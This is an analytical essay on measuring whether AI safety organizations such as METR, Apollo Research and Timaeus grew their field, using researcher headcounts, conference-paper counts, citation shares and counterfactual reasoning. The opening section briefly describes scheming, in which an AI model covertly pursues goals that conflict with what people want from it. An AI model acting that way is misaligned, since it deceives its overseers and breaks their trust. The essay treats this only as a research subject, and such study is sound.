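# Measuring whether a dedicated AI safety organization grew its field

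## What it means for an organization to grow a field

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. It includes technical research, testing new models and policy work. A dedicated organization is one founded to work on a single problem that few others were working on at the time. METR, a nonprofit, tests the most advanced AI agents for dangerous capabilities so that people outside the companies can judge whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. Apollo Research started in London in 2023 to detect deception in AI models, and now concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. Timaeus, also founded in 2023, works on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training.

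The founders of such organizations tend to want others to work on the same problems. Timaeus planned from the start to spend part of its time bringing established mathematicians, physicists and biologists into alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), because the field was short of senior researchers and mentors. When Apollo Research (2026) became a for-profit public benefit corporation, it named the field of evaluations and the science of scheming as possible uses for the money left in its old non-profit. Funders also have reasons to look beyond single organizations. In *Field Building for Population-Level Change*, Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues (2020) studied more than 35 social causes for the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy to foundations and nonprofits. They found funders increasingly convinced that enlarging single organizations does not solve complex social problems.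 If only one team studies a problem, progress also depends on that team's approach, which may be wrong. Timaeus conceded at its founding that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions, the abrupt changes in training on which its approach depends, are in neural networks.

Even if others do take up the problem, it is hard to tell whether they did so because of the organization, since AI safety was growing anyway. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. An organization that opened during such a rise could have seen its topic grow even if nobody had read its work.

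### What counts as growth

Farnham and colleagues define a field as the people and organizations working on a common social problem, often with a shared body of knowledge. They had causes such as tobacco control and bail reform in mind and excluded academic disciplines. AI safety falls somewhere in between, since its members want to avert a harm and much of what they produce is research, but the definition fits well enough. One field can also be part of another, as bail reform is part of criminal justice reform and the study of scheming is part of AI safety. Anyone measuring a field's size therefore has to choose its boundary. A narrow boundary, such as papers that use the organization's own term for the problem, misses people who study the same thing under another name, while a wide one includes hundreds of people who have never heard of the organization.

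Field growth is an increase in the people and institutions working on the problem, and in the work they produce, outside the organization. For example, the field would begin to grow if a physics department with no ties to Timaeus started its own project on how structure forms in training, but not if Timaeus only doubled its own staff and output of papers.

"No ties" needs a test because many people in AI safety are already connected. The founding community consists of the organization's staff, alumni, regular co-authors and shared funders at the time when work on the problem began. METR's would be large. According to Transformer, METR began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired from funding and recruiting organizations linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement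 whose donors pay for much of AI safety. When a former colleague of these people starts testing AI capabilities with a grant from the same donors, the field has hardly grown beyond its founding community. Membership is fixed at the time work began because otherwise every newcomer who wrote a few papers with METR would become an insider, and the more people the organization drew in, the less outside growth there would be to count.

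A field can also grow without making progress on the problem it studies. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Heising-Simons Foundation spent roughly $107 million between 2011 and 2023 trying to build a field around mathematics for young children. Prominent early-childhood journals published 50 papers on the subject in the five years leading up to 2012 and 304 between 2018 and 2022. Fourth-grade mathematics scores meanwhile stayed largely flat or fell, with a sharp drop after COVID-19. The scores do not prove the research useless, since a pandemic intervened and research takes years to reach classrooms, but the number of papers did not show whether children were learning more mathematics. AI safety has no equivalent of test scores for its gravest concerns, which are about events that have not happened yet, so it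 is more tempting to treat the number of papers as a measure of progress.

### Four indicators

Four things are practical to count when measuring whether a problem has spread beyond the people who first worked on it. Each can rise even if the organization had no effect.

Outside citations are references to the organization's papers by authors beyond the founding community. They show that those authors know the work, but not that it changed anyone's plans. A researcher who had already decided to study scheming needs a source for the idea and will usually cite whoever published it first. If the organization had not published a result and another group had done so a few months later, that group would have received the citations, and the later papers would have been much the same.

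Alumni placement is the share of an organization's former staff or fellows who go on to work on AI safety elsewhere. A programme that admits only people already set on a career in the field will have a high placement rate even if it teaches them nothing.

An organization's concepts can also appear in developers' policies, especially in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how AI companies test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and what the companies will do if they find any. METR prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and it reports that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. Similar policies might exist even without METR's influence, because companies facing the same risks and the same questions from governments could have worked out their own thresholds, perhaps later and in different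 terms.

Independent new groups are teams that people outside the founding community set up to work on the same problem. (A spin-off, founded by an organization's former staff or fellows, may owe more to the organization but is weaker evidence that interest in the problem has spread.) Some independent groups would form even without the organization, because funders with new money need places to put it. That money can move quickly. Leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute founded Resolution, a large alignment nonprofit, in 2026. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's founders say the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and they expect much more philanthropic money to follow. With such funding available, new groups will form on many topics, including topics that no dedicated organization has promoted.

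### The half of the comparison that nobody sees

On the page Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the company writes that its 2024 findings on scheming "shifted the field". A claim of that kind compares the history that happened with one that did not. The history that did not happen is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the organization had not existed. Let Y stand for whatever one is measuring, such as the number of outside researchers on the problem in a given year. Then:

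effect = Y(with the organization) − Y(without the organization)

Records can supply Y(with the organization) but not Y(without the organization), because we can observe only the history in which the organization existed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and every method of estimating the effect substitutes a defensible estimate for the missing number. Over the years, the missing number traces the background trend, which is the growth the area would have had without the organization. A simple before-and-after comparison omits this trend, so it attributes all growth since the founding to the organization.

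Someone deciding whether to fund an organization needs to compare the field as it is with the field as it would be if the organization didn't exist but its people did. For example, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the research agenda that Timaeus contributes to. A world without Timaeus would still have Murfet in it, and presumably some papers that apply his mathematics to neural networks.

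Nothmann and colleagues would ask only whether a funder contributed to a change, without attributing a definite share of it to the funder, because they think no single funder can claim a change across a whole population. That is a sensible response to thin evidence, but an organization can contribute to something that would have happened regardless. Their approach therefore leaves their own opening question, how a funder would know that $100 million had been worth spending, largely unanswered.

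A raw figure can differ from an organization's actual effect for several reasons. One is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from whom or what the organization picked rather than what it did. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have entered alignment research another way, so their later careers partly reflect whom MATS admitted. The same problem applies to topics, since founders who are good at spotting what is about to become popular will look influential.

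Displacement is a gain in one place offset by an equal loss elsewhere. For example, suppose one of the organization's alumni takes a research job, and the equally good candidate who would otherwise have had it goes back to ordinary software work. The organization can count a placement even though the field has not grown.

Spillover is an effect of the organization on the people or topics that serve as its comparison group. Suppose an evaluator compares the growth of research on scheming with that of research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users. If methods from Apollo help both sets of researchers, both topics grow and the gap between them understates Apollo's effect. The gap can also overstate it. If ten researchers move from sycophancy to scheming, the gap widens by twenty although AI safety has gained nobody.

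Acceleration means making something happen sooner when it would have happened eventually anyway. The MATS survey includes answers that describe this effect and answers that describe creating something that would not otherwise exist. One respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The answer about Timaeus was more cautious, saying that something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but more than a year later. Both answers are guesses by people close to the events about what would have happened without MATS. A simple count of new organizations would treat the two cases alike, even though the effects they describe are very different.

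### Growth that comes two years early

In a hypothetical case, an organization opens in 2020, when five outside researchers work on its problem. The problem has room for a hundred, and the number of researchers would have reached that level with or without the organization.

| Year | Outside researchers with the organization | Without it | Effect in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
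| 2021 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 2023 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2024 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 2025 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 2026 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 2027 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 2028 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

From 2020 on, the field reaches each size two years earlier because of the organization. In 2024 the organization accounts for 50 of the 70 researchers. By 2028 it accounts for none, because the field would have had the same 100 researchers without it. An evaluator who compared that 100 with the initial 5 would wrongly credit the organization with adding 95 researchers.

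The organization has still achieved something, because the work began earlier. When the final size is fixed, *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) calculates the gain as the eventual size minus the current size, multiplied by the time advanced. Here that is (100 − 5) × 2, or 190 researcher-years, which is also the sum of the table's last column. Even a small advance can produce a large gain. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people is growing by ten a day towards 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day, which adds 90,000 days of work, or about 25 years for each recruit. Cotton-Barratt warns that this probably overstates the value of recruitment, since ten new members do not advance everyone else's awareness of the movement by a day.

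The formula values a year of work equally whenever it is done, and many people in AI safety would reject that. Resolution expects that AI far beyond human ability may arrive within a few years. If the work in the invented case had to be finished by the end of 2025, outside researchers would have put in 235 years of work with the organization and 85 without it. Someone who believes in such a deadline may see speeding up the field by two years as most of what an organization could hope to achieve, but it matters much less to someone who expects decades of further work.

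### Effects below zero

The effect can also be negative. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a movement of 10,000 people that will grow to a million. It can gain 300 members immediately by doing something controversial that puts off 1% of the people who might ever join. That 1% eventually amounts to 10,000 people, and over the twenty years after growth levels off, the controversial action destroys more than twice as much work as it creates. The action looks worthwhile at first because 1% of the movement's current size is only 100 people.

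A dedicated organization could do this kind of damage by making its topic look closed or disreputable. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Krueger had earlier collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, and one was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Critics of research on scheming make a similar complaint in a paper that Transformer quotes. They note that most of the papers on scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community, and they see a risk of repeating the mistakes of the ape-language researchers of fifty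 years ago.

All this is evidence about attitudes, and nobody has counted the researchers they kept away. Counting them would be hard, since a student who avoids a topic because it seems to belong to a clique does not appear in any of the four indicators. Saphra also says that safety is now a very popular subject in computer science departments.

Hiring can also do harm. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who could help found new organizations are already scarce, and that recruiting them may worsen the shortage. It does not plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and says this may unintentionally reduce their opportunities.

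## Counts of researchers and papers across AI safety

The growth of AI safety as a whole gives a first estimate of the background trend. If the number of people studying scheming tripled while the total number of safety researchers also tripled, the topic grew only as fast as the field.

### How many people work on AI safety

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forum post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). About 300 did technical research and 100 worked on policy, governance and similar questions. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* reports a careers advice nonprofit's estimate, also about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. In September 2025 the forum post's author repeated the exercise and counted about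 1,100 people, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Taken at face value, the 2022 and 2025 counts imply that the field grew by about 40% a year.

Both of the author's counts rest on a list of organizations and an estimate of how many people at each work on safety. In 2025 the author found organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then used team pages, LinkedIn and publications to make what the author called an intuitive guess at each headcount. The list had 68 active technical organizations and 45 non-technical ones. The author estimated 31 people at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 8 at Timaeus. The total includes those 58 people, although an organization's own staff do not count as growth in the rest of its field.

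Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, objected that the method measures employment at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, so it misses academics who work on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. The same reader put CHAI's technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. The list counted 25 non-technical people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them fit the description. Apart Research was listed twice by mistake, once with 10 people and once with 40.

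The 2022 total of 277 technical researchers (which the author rounded up to 300) included 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers, graduate students and MATS participants. The 2025 list has no row for such people. Leaving them out of the 2022 total raises annual growth in technical staff from 31% to 47%. However, better searching in 2025 makes growth look faster than it was. The groups named in the 2022 post had 197 technical researchers then and between 200 and 235 in 2025, depending on which figure for Apart is right, so nearly all the increase comes from groups that the 2022 post did not name. Some of these were new, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff. Others, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018 and has 20, were missing from the first list.

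The starting point was also very uncertain, with the author's range for 2022 running from 140 to 761 people. The field might therefore have grown eightfold by 2025, or by less than 50%. The range is probably too wide, because it comes from adding up the lowest and highest figures for every organization, and those figures would not all be too high or all be too low. Still, "nearly tripled" is only a rough description of the growth.

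### A fivefold rise that is partly better counting

The non-technical count grew from 100 to 500 people in three years, or 71% a year. But the curve the author fitted to the 2025 data rises by only about 30% a year, which would have brought the count to 220 over the same period. Comparing the two lists organization by organization helps explain the gap.

| Non-technical staff | 2022 list | 2025 list |
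|---|---|---|
| 12 organizations on both lists | 76 | 166 |
| 13 organizations that existed by 2022 but were not on that list | – | 128 |
| 20 organizations or teams dating from 2023 or later | – | 195 |
| Allowance for people elsewhere | 10 | – |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

The twelve organizations on both lists grew by about 30% a year. Even that rate may be too high, because the author seems to have applied a looser standard to the second list. In 2022 the author lowered the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre from 10 people to 4 after sceptical readers objected, but the 2025 estimate was 25.

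The 13 organizations in the second row matter more. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, which work largely on AI's present effects on society. The 2022 post had limited AI safety to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent), so it might have excluded them even if the author had thought of them. If all 13 were already as large in 2022 as in 2025, the 2022 total should have been about 204, and growth since then was 34% a year instead of the 78% that the unrounded totals in the table imply. Some of the 13 must have grown since 2022, so the true rate is between the two.

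The fit that produced the 30% makes an assumption similar to the one behind the lower figure, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. It treats every organization as having had its 2025 staff since the year it was founded. This puts 294 people in non-technical work in 2022, more than three times as many as the author counted at the time. It also gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people, compared with about 50 in the model. Overcounting the early years makes later growth look slower. The 2022 post instead assumed that each organization grew steadily from zero, and arrived at 28% annual growth for technical researchers, compared with 21% in the 2025 version.

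Some evidence from outside the lists suggests real growth. The author found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose these tags themselves, and some of the 300 may have been doing the same work earlier under another name.

Figures that may be newer than September 2025 are rougher. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives "probably around 1,000" for alignment and control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), but the 2025 list also covers other areas. Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, and mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned but has not published. AI safety research fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026.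 If even half of them found work in the field, it would roughly double within a year, so a 2025 headcount is a poor guide to the field's size at the end of 2026.

### Papers at the main conferences

Papers are easier to count than people, since conferences publish complete lists of what they accept. A 2026 project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

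| Year | Safety papers | Safety as a share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, but the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been 40 safety papers in 2026. Safety's share of accepted papers, which adjusts for the conferences' growth, rose about 25-fold. The share is also less affected by missing data. The 2026 count leaves out one conference, but adding it should change the share little, because the three conferences have had similar proportions of safety papers.

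The steepest step came between 2023 and 2024, when the share rose 2.7-fold in a single year. An organization that opened in 2023 started just before it. From 2023 to 2026 the share of safety papers as a whole grew about 5.5-fold, so if papers on the organization's topic merely quintupled their share of accepted papers over those years, the topic was slightly losing ground within AI safety. (Choosing a closer comparison than the whole field is a subject of its own.)

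For many topics the conference data are too thin for such a comparison. Interpretability has 657 papers over the eight years and alignment training has 457. Scheming and deception, Apollo's subject, has 34, and dangerous-capability evaluations, METR's, have 55. Control has 9 papers, biorisk has 3, and AI welfare has 2, so one more paper would raise the AI welfare total by half. Timaeus's work on how structure forms during training is hard to distinguish in the data because it is counted with the many other interpretability papers. Each paper also gets only one topic, so a study that uses interpretability to detect scheming may not count towards scheming.

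The model labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research. Wrongly labelling one in a hundred of the others would have produced about 27 false positives, so the false positive rate for that year must have been lower. It may be higher for later papers, because as words like "alignment" and "safety" become common in abstracts, a model that sees only the title and abstract may mistake a paper on ordinary chatbot training for safety research. A false positive rate of one in a hundred in 2026 would account for about 110 of the 999 papers labelled as safety research that year. The people who ran the project acknowledge that the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as hallucination, explainability and fairness is fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it.

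Counts of conference papers also leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world." If safety researchers who used to write blog posts began sending their work to conferences, the share of conference papers about safety would rise even if nobody did more research. Counts that include blogs can also be incomplete. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an automated count of posts by AI companies, noticed that it seemed to have missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work.

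### How much of the growth comes from known safety organizations

The same project searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. In 2019 it found such a link in 5 of the 9 papers, and in 2026 in 150 of the 954 whose text it could retrieve. Between those years the annual number of safety papers therefore rose by 945, and the number with a link rose by 145:

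(150 − 5) / (954 − 9) = 145 / 945 ≈ 15%

The other 85% of the added papers have no visible connection to anyone on the list. The search covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments, and by the project's own estimate it missed about a tenth of affiliations. Correcting for this raises the 2026 figure from 15% to about 17%.

Dedicated organizations account for even less, because the list also includes large AI companies and funders. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers across all years, and OpenAI researchers on 74. Because funders are included, a university paper that thanks Open Philanthropy for a grant counts as linked. When the project assigned each paper to the organization that had presumably led the work, MATS came first with 48, about 2% of all the safety papers. Even that count is generous, since a fellowship programme gets credit for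 a paper that only mentions it in the acknowledgments.

The 15% figure is based on whose names are on papers, and the organizations' actual effect could be much larger or smaller. If half of the 145 linked papers would have appeared anyway, because their authors would have done similar work at a university, and the organizations influenced nobody else, their effect would be about 72 papers, or 8% of the increase. If all 145 linked papers and a quarter of the 800 added papers without a link depended on the organizations, the effect would be 345 papers, or 37%. Both sets of assumptions fit the data. A paper without a link may also come from someone inside a founding community, such as a former METR employee who now works at a university and thanks nobody on the list.

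The people who ran the project concluded that future efforts should do more to improve the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, and less to add papers and researchers. This doesn't follow from the 15%, though it may be good advice. If much of the unlinked work depends on ideas or training from the organizations, cutting back on recruitment could slow the growth of that work too.

### How the boundary changes the answer

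All these figures depend on what counts as AI safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a research observatory that tracks AI publications, counts about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. The conference project found 114 for 2019 to 2022. Much of the difference comes from ETO covering far more than three conferences, but its definition is also wider. ETO includes any research meant to ensure that AI systems do what they are intended to do, with few adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. Its prominent research clusters include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from).

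By that definition, safety research grew 315% from 2017 to 2022, about 33% a year, and made up 2% of all AI research. The narrower conference count rose from 9 papers in 2019 to 48 in 2022, or 75% a year. An evaluator could therefore use either 33% or 75% as the background trend for roughly the same period, and reach opposite conclusions about an organization whose topic grew 50% a year.

Counts that define AI safety broadly also show growth that began before most of today's dedicated organizations existed. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched databases of academic publications for eleven subjects, from value alignment to privacy, and found a significant increase in activity from 2015 onwards. Interpretability, including explainable AI, contributed most to the increase. They thought the larger subjects grew mainly because of near-term uses in fields such as medicine and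 transport. The most common techniques in the articles they found include decision trees and fuzzy systems, which have little to do with the models that METR tests.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes alignment work as having split into two largely parallel tracks, with safety research addressing deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and ethics research addressing present harms and social bias. Growth in fairness research is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without an organization that studies scheming, since researchers in the two tracks seldom work on the same questions. But counting only scheming research would leave nothing to compare it with.

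### What else was driving growth

The 2022 post's curve, fitted to earlier growth, gave 484 technical researchers for 2025, but the author's corrected count for that year was 604, about a quarter more. The field's growth may have sped up after 2022, though more thorough searching could also explain the difference. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is one possible cause. The jump in conference papers is consistent with this, since researchers would have written most of the 2024 papers in 2023 and early 2024, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to language models. But the 2025 list gives 2023 as the founding year of METR, Apollo Research and Timaeus, so timing alone cannot separate their influence from ChatGPT's.

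More capable models would probably have attracted researchers even if ChatGPT had never become famous. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* predicted in 2022 that growth would continue because funding was increasing, advanced AI would become easier to believe in, and experiments on current systems would reveal more about future ones. None of these reasons depends on a particular organization. By 2024 safety had also become respectable in mainstream machine learning. *You should go to ML conferences* classifies about a third of the best-paper award winners at ICML as relevant to safety or alignment.

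AI companies were hiring quickly too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled in size. Only a small part of this hiring was for safety work. Between the two headcounts, Anthropic's technical safety staff rose from 15 to 40 and DeepMind's from 20 to 30. One reader thought DeepMind's team had already passed 40.

Applications to MATS are an imperfect measure of interest in AI safety among people not yet in the field. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, or about 170% a year, which is far faster than any estimate of growth in jobs. However, one person can apply to several cohorts, and a rise may reflect the reputation of MATS as well as that of AI safety. Later figures will be harder to interpret because two changes could bring in more applications even if interest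 stayed the same. MATS shortened its application for the summer 2026 cohort so that most people could finish it in an hour or two (MATS, 2026), and it is adding an autumn cohort, which will bring it to three fellowships a year.

Governments also began employing safety researchers. The 2025 headcount includes 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart, both of which it dates to 2023, and 50 at the European AI Office, which it dates to 2024. These 135 people make up about 18% of the apparent increase since 2022. Some of them may not belong to the background trend. If a safety organization helped persuade a government to open its institute, subtracting the institute's staff would remove part of the effect an evaluator is trying to measure.

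## Citations and co-authorship outside the founding community

Field-wide counts do not show whether the researchers who joined AI safety ever used a particular organization's work. Citations are more direct evidence, because each one connects a later paper to an earlier one. An evaluator can measure how far the work has spread beyond the founding community in four steps:

1. List the organization's papers and the date on which each first appeared.
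2. List the members of the founding community, using affiliations, past co-authorship, alumni records and funders.
3. Find every paper that cites one of the organization's. Label it inside if any of its authors belongs to the founding community, and outside if none does.
4. For each year, divide the citations from outside papers by all citations. The result is the outside share.

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers research up to 2020 on the safety of transformative AI, usually assigns a paper to an organization if an author lists the organization as an affiliation or acknowledges its funding. That rule can miss work supported by BERI, one of the 17 organizations covered, because BERI does not ask researchers to acknowledge its help. The database also redates a preprint when a journal publishes it. One paper that had been available since at least 2017 is listed under 2020,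 so a 2018 citation of it would appear to predate the paper itself.

The founding community is harder to define, especially its funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, and its grantees include universities and individual researchers. Counting everyone with a grant from METR's early donors as an insider will leave many people who have never dealt with METR out of the outside share, but counting none of them will make a group that the same donors set up look independent. Reporting the share both ways is safest. Treating a paper as inside when only one of its ten authors is a former employee is also cautious, since it makes outside growth harder to find.

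### A rising share without rising interest

Network researchers often express the balance between outside and inside ties as an external–internal index, which Everett and Borgatti (2012), in *Categorical attribute based centrality*, trace to a 1988 study of friendships within organizations. With E for the number of external ties and I for internal ones, here citations from outside and inside papers:

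index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when all citations come from inside the founding community, to +1, when all come from outside. With 300 outside citations and 200 inside ones, it is (300 − 200)/500, or 0.2. The index equals twice the outside share, minus one, so it contains the same information as that share.

The number and share of citations from outside the founding community can both rise when outsiders are no more interested than before. Suppose the founding community writes 100 papers a year that cite the organization an average of twice each, and outsiders write 1,000 papers on related subjects that cite it an average of 0.3 times each. If the number of outside papers triples and nothing else changes, outside citations rise from 300 to 900 a year, and their share of the total rises from 60% to about 82%.

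| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inside papers | 100 | 100 |
| Outside papers | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Inside citations (2 per paper) | 200 | 200 |
| Outside citations (0.3 per paper) | 300 | 900 |
| Outside share | 60% | 82% |
| Index | 0.20 | 0.64 |

Parts of AI safety have grown much faster than this. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on several hundred dated events, reports about 34 preprints on mechanistic interpretability and closely related techniques in 2020 and 657 in 2025. If the outside pool in the example grew by the same factor while the founding community wrote no more than before, the outside share would reach 97%.

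The remedy is to divide each count by the number of papers that could have cited the organization. Everett and Borgatti recommend a correction of this kind when groups differ in size and the aim is to measure people's preferences. With rates of 0.3 and 2 in place of the totals, the index is (0.3 − 2)/(0.3 + 2), or −0.74, both before and after the pool triples. The uncorrected index is still the right one for describing who cites the organization, but zero is then a poor benchmark for neutrality. If insiders and outsiders in the example cited at the same rate, the uncorrected index would be 0.82 before the growth and 0.94 after it. Niezink (2025) argues in *The E-I index uncovered* that the index means little without the right reference value, and that researchers often misread its significance tests.

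Rates can also understate an organization's influence. If the outside pool tripled because the organization persuaded people to study its problem, the citation rate would stay at 0.3 and wouldn't reflect the organization's main achievement. Very successful ideas may also stop attracting citations, because researchers who use a standard technique often don't cite the people who first proposed it. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by the same history's count, as the technique became standard practice. An evaluator should therefore report the rate and the size of the pool together.

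### Comparison papers

The pool of potential citing papers has to be defined, and a broad definition will include many papers that had no reason to cite the organization. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson dealt with a similar problem in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*. Most citations to a Californian patent may come from California only because most research of that kind happens there. They therefore compared citing patents with control patents from similar technologies, and checked how often each group came from the same place as the cited patent. Citations were more local than the existing concentration of research would predict.

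For a safety organization, the control group would be papers on the same topic and from the same year that do not cite it. Suppose outsiders wrote 82% of the papers that cite Apollo Research and 97% of the controls. Apollo's citations would then come from insiders more often than is typical for the topic, even though most came from outsiders.

The match on topic has to be close, because a small mismatch could hide a real difference between insiders and outsiders. Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1998), in *International Knowledge Flows*, found that inventors in the same country were typically 30 to 80% more likely to cite each other than inventors in different countries, while patents in the same technical class were about 100 times as likely to cite each other as patents in different classes. They also found that citations within a firm come sooner than others. If the same is true of safety organizations,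 the outside share of a paper's citations will tend to rise as it ages, so an evaluator should compare papers of the same age.

The organization's own papers also need a comparison group, so an evaluator can pair each one with a paper by someone else on a similar topic, published at about the same time and in a similar venue, and see which paper outsiders cite more. Comparing how the two citation rates change over time turns this into a difference-in-differences design. Even a large gap does not show that the organization changed what anyone worked on, because its papers may simply have been better or easier to find.

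### Which citations show uptake

Some citations are much stronger evidence than others that the field grew. A researcher who runs Apollo's tests for scheming on a new model has taken up the problem, and so has one who tries to replicate the result or argues in print that the tests are misleading. This holds even if the critic concludes that the danger is smaller than Apollo believes. A paper that lists Apollo among ten references to show that people worry about deception only mentions Apollo's work in passing.

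If 90 of the 300 outside citations in the earlier example were uptake, and 90 of the later 900 were, then outside use of the organization's work did not grow even though outside citations tripled. Separating the two kinds of citation requires two people to read the passage around each citation, or at least around a random sample of them, and label it independently.

Citation databases, like conference counts, miss much informal writing, and including it can change the direction of a trend. In the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, technical safety papers from all organizations fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020. With blog and forum posts included, the count rose from 125 to 161, though the compilers describe their coverage of such posts as haphazard.

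Leaving out forum posts probably makes an organization's readership look more external than it is. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first earn the trust of existing ones. These writers are more likely than the average machine learning academic to belong to a founding community. If insiders in the first example also cited the organization 200 times in forum posts, the outside share would be 300 out of 700, or 43%, instead of 60%. The omissions can also make the outside share look too low, because some outsiders post on these forums and government and company reports can contain outside citations that the databases miss.

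### What citation data exist

Nobody appears to have published a study of a named AI safety organization that counts citations from outside the founding community separately. The closest is the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which totals the Google Scholar citations of about 360 papers published by 17 organizations between 2016 and 2020. When several organizations shared a paper, its citations were divided equally among them. The database does not record who cited the papers, and its software could not date the citations, so the totals cannot show whether an organization's readership spread beyond that community. The data also stop before METR, Apollo and Timaeus were founded.

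The compilers worked out how often each pair of organizations collaborated, which would help in deciding which organizations belong to a founding community. They warned against relying on citation totals, which at best reflect how much people discussed a paper. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those about driverless cars, tend to have wider audiences and can dominate the rankings.

Rules about affiliation also made a large difference. One reader pointed out that the list included a paper Dan Hendrycks wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted another of his first-author papers from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. One of the compilers replied that the omitted paper would probably have been written even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. The reader thought that similar papers would have appeared within three years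 anyway, but that it was unreasonable to demand more than that. By that standard, a well-cited paper may show little more than that the work happened sooner.

Later work has not filled the gap. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* breaks down citations by country and reports that 44% of the most-cited safety articles had American-affiliated authors. A follow-up study suggested in the 2026 count of conference papers would examine whether papers linked to safety organizations cite independent ones, but the measure described here requires knowing whether independent papers cite those linked to the organizations.

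### Who writes papers with whom

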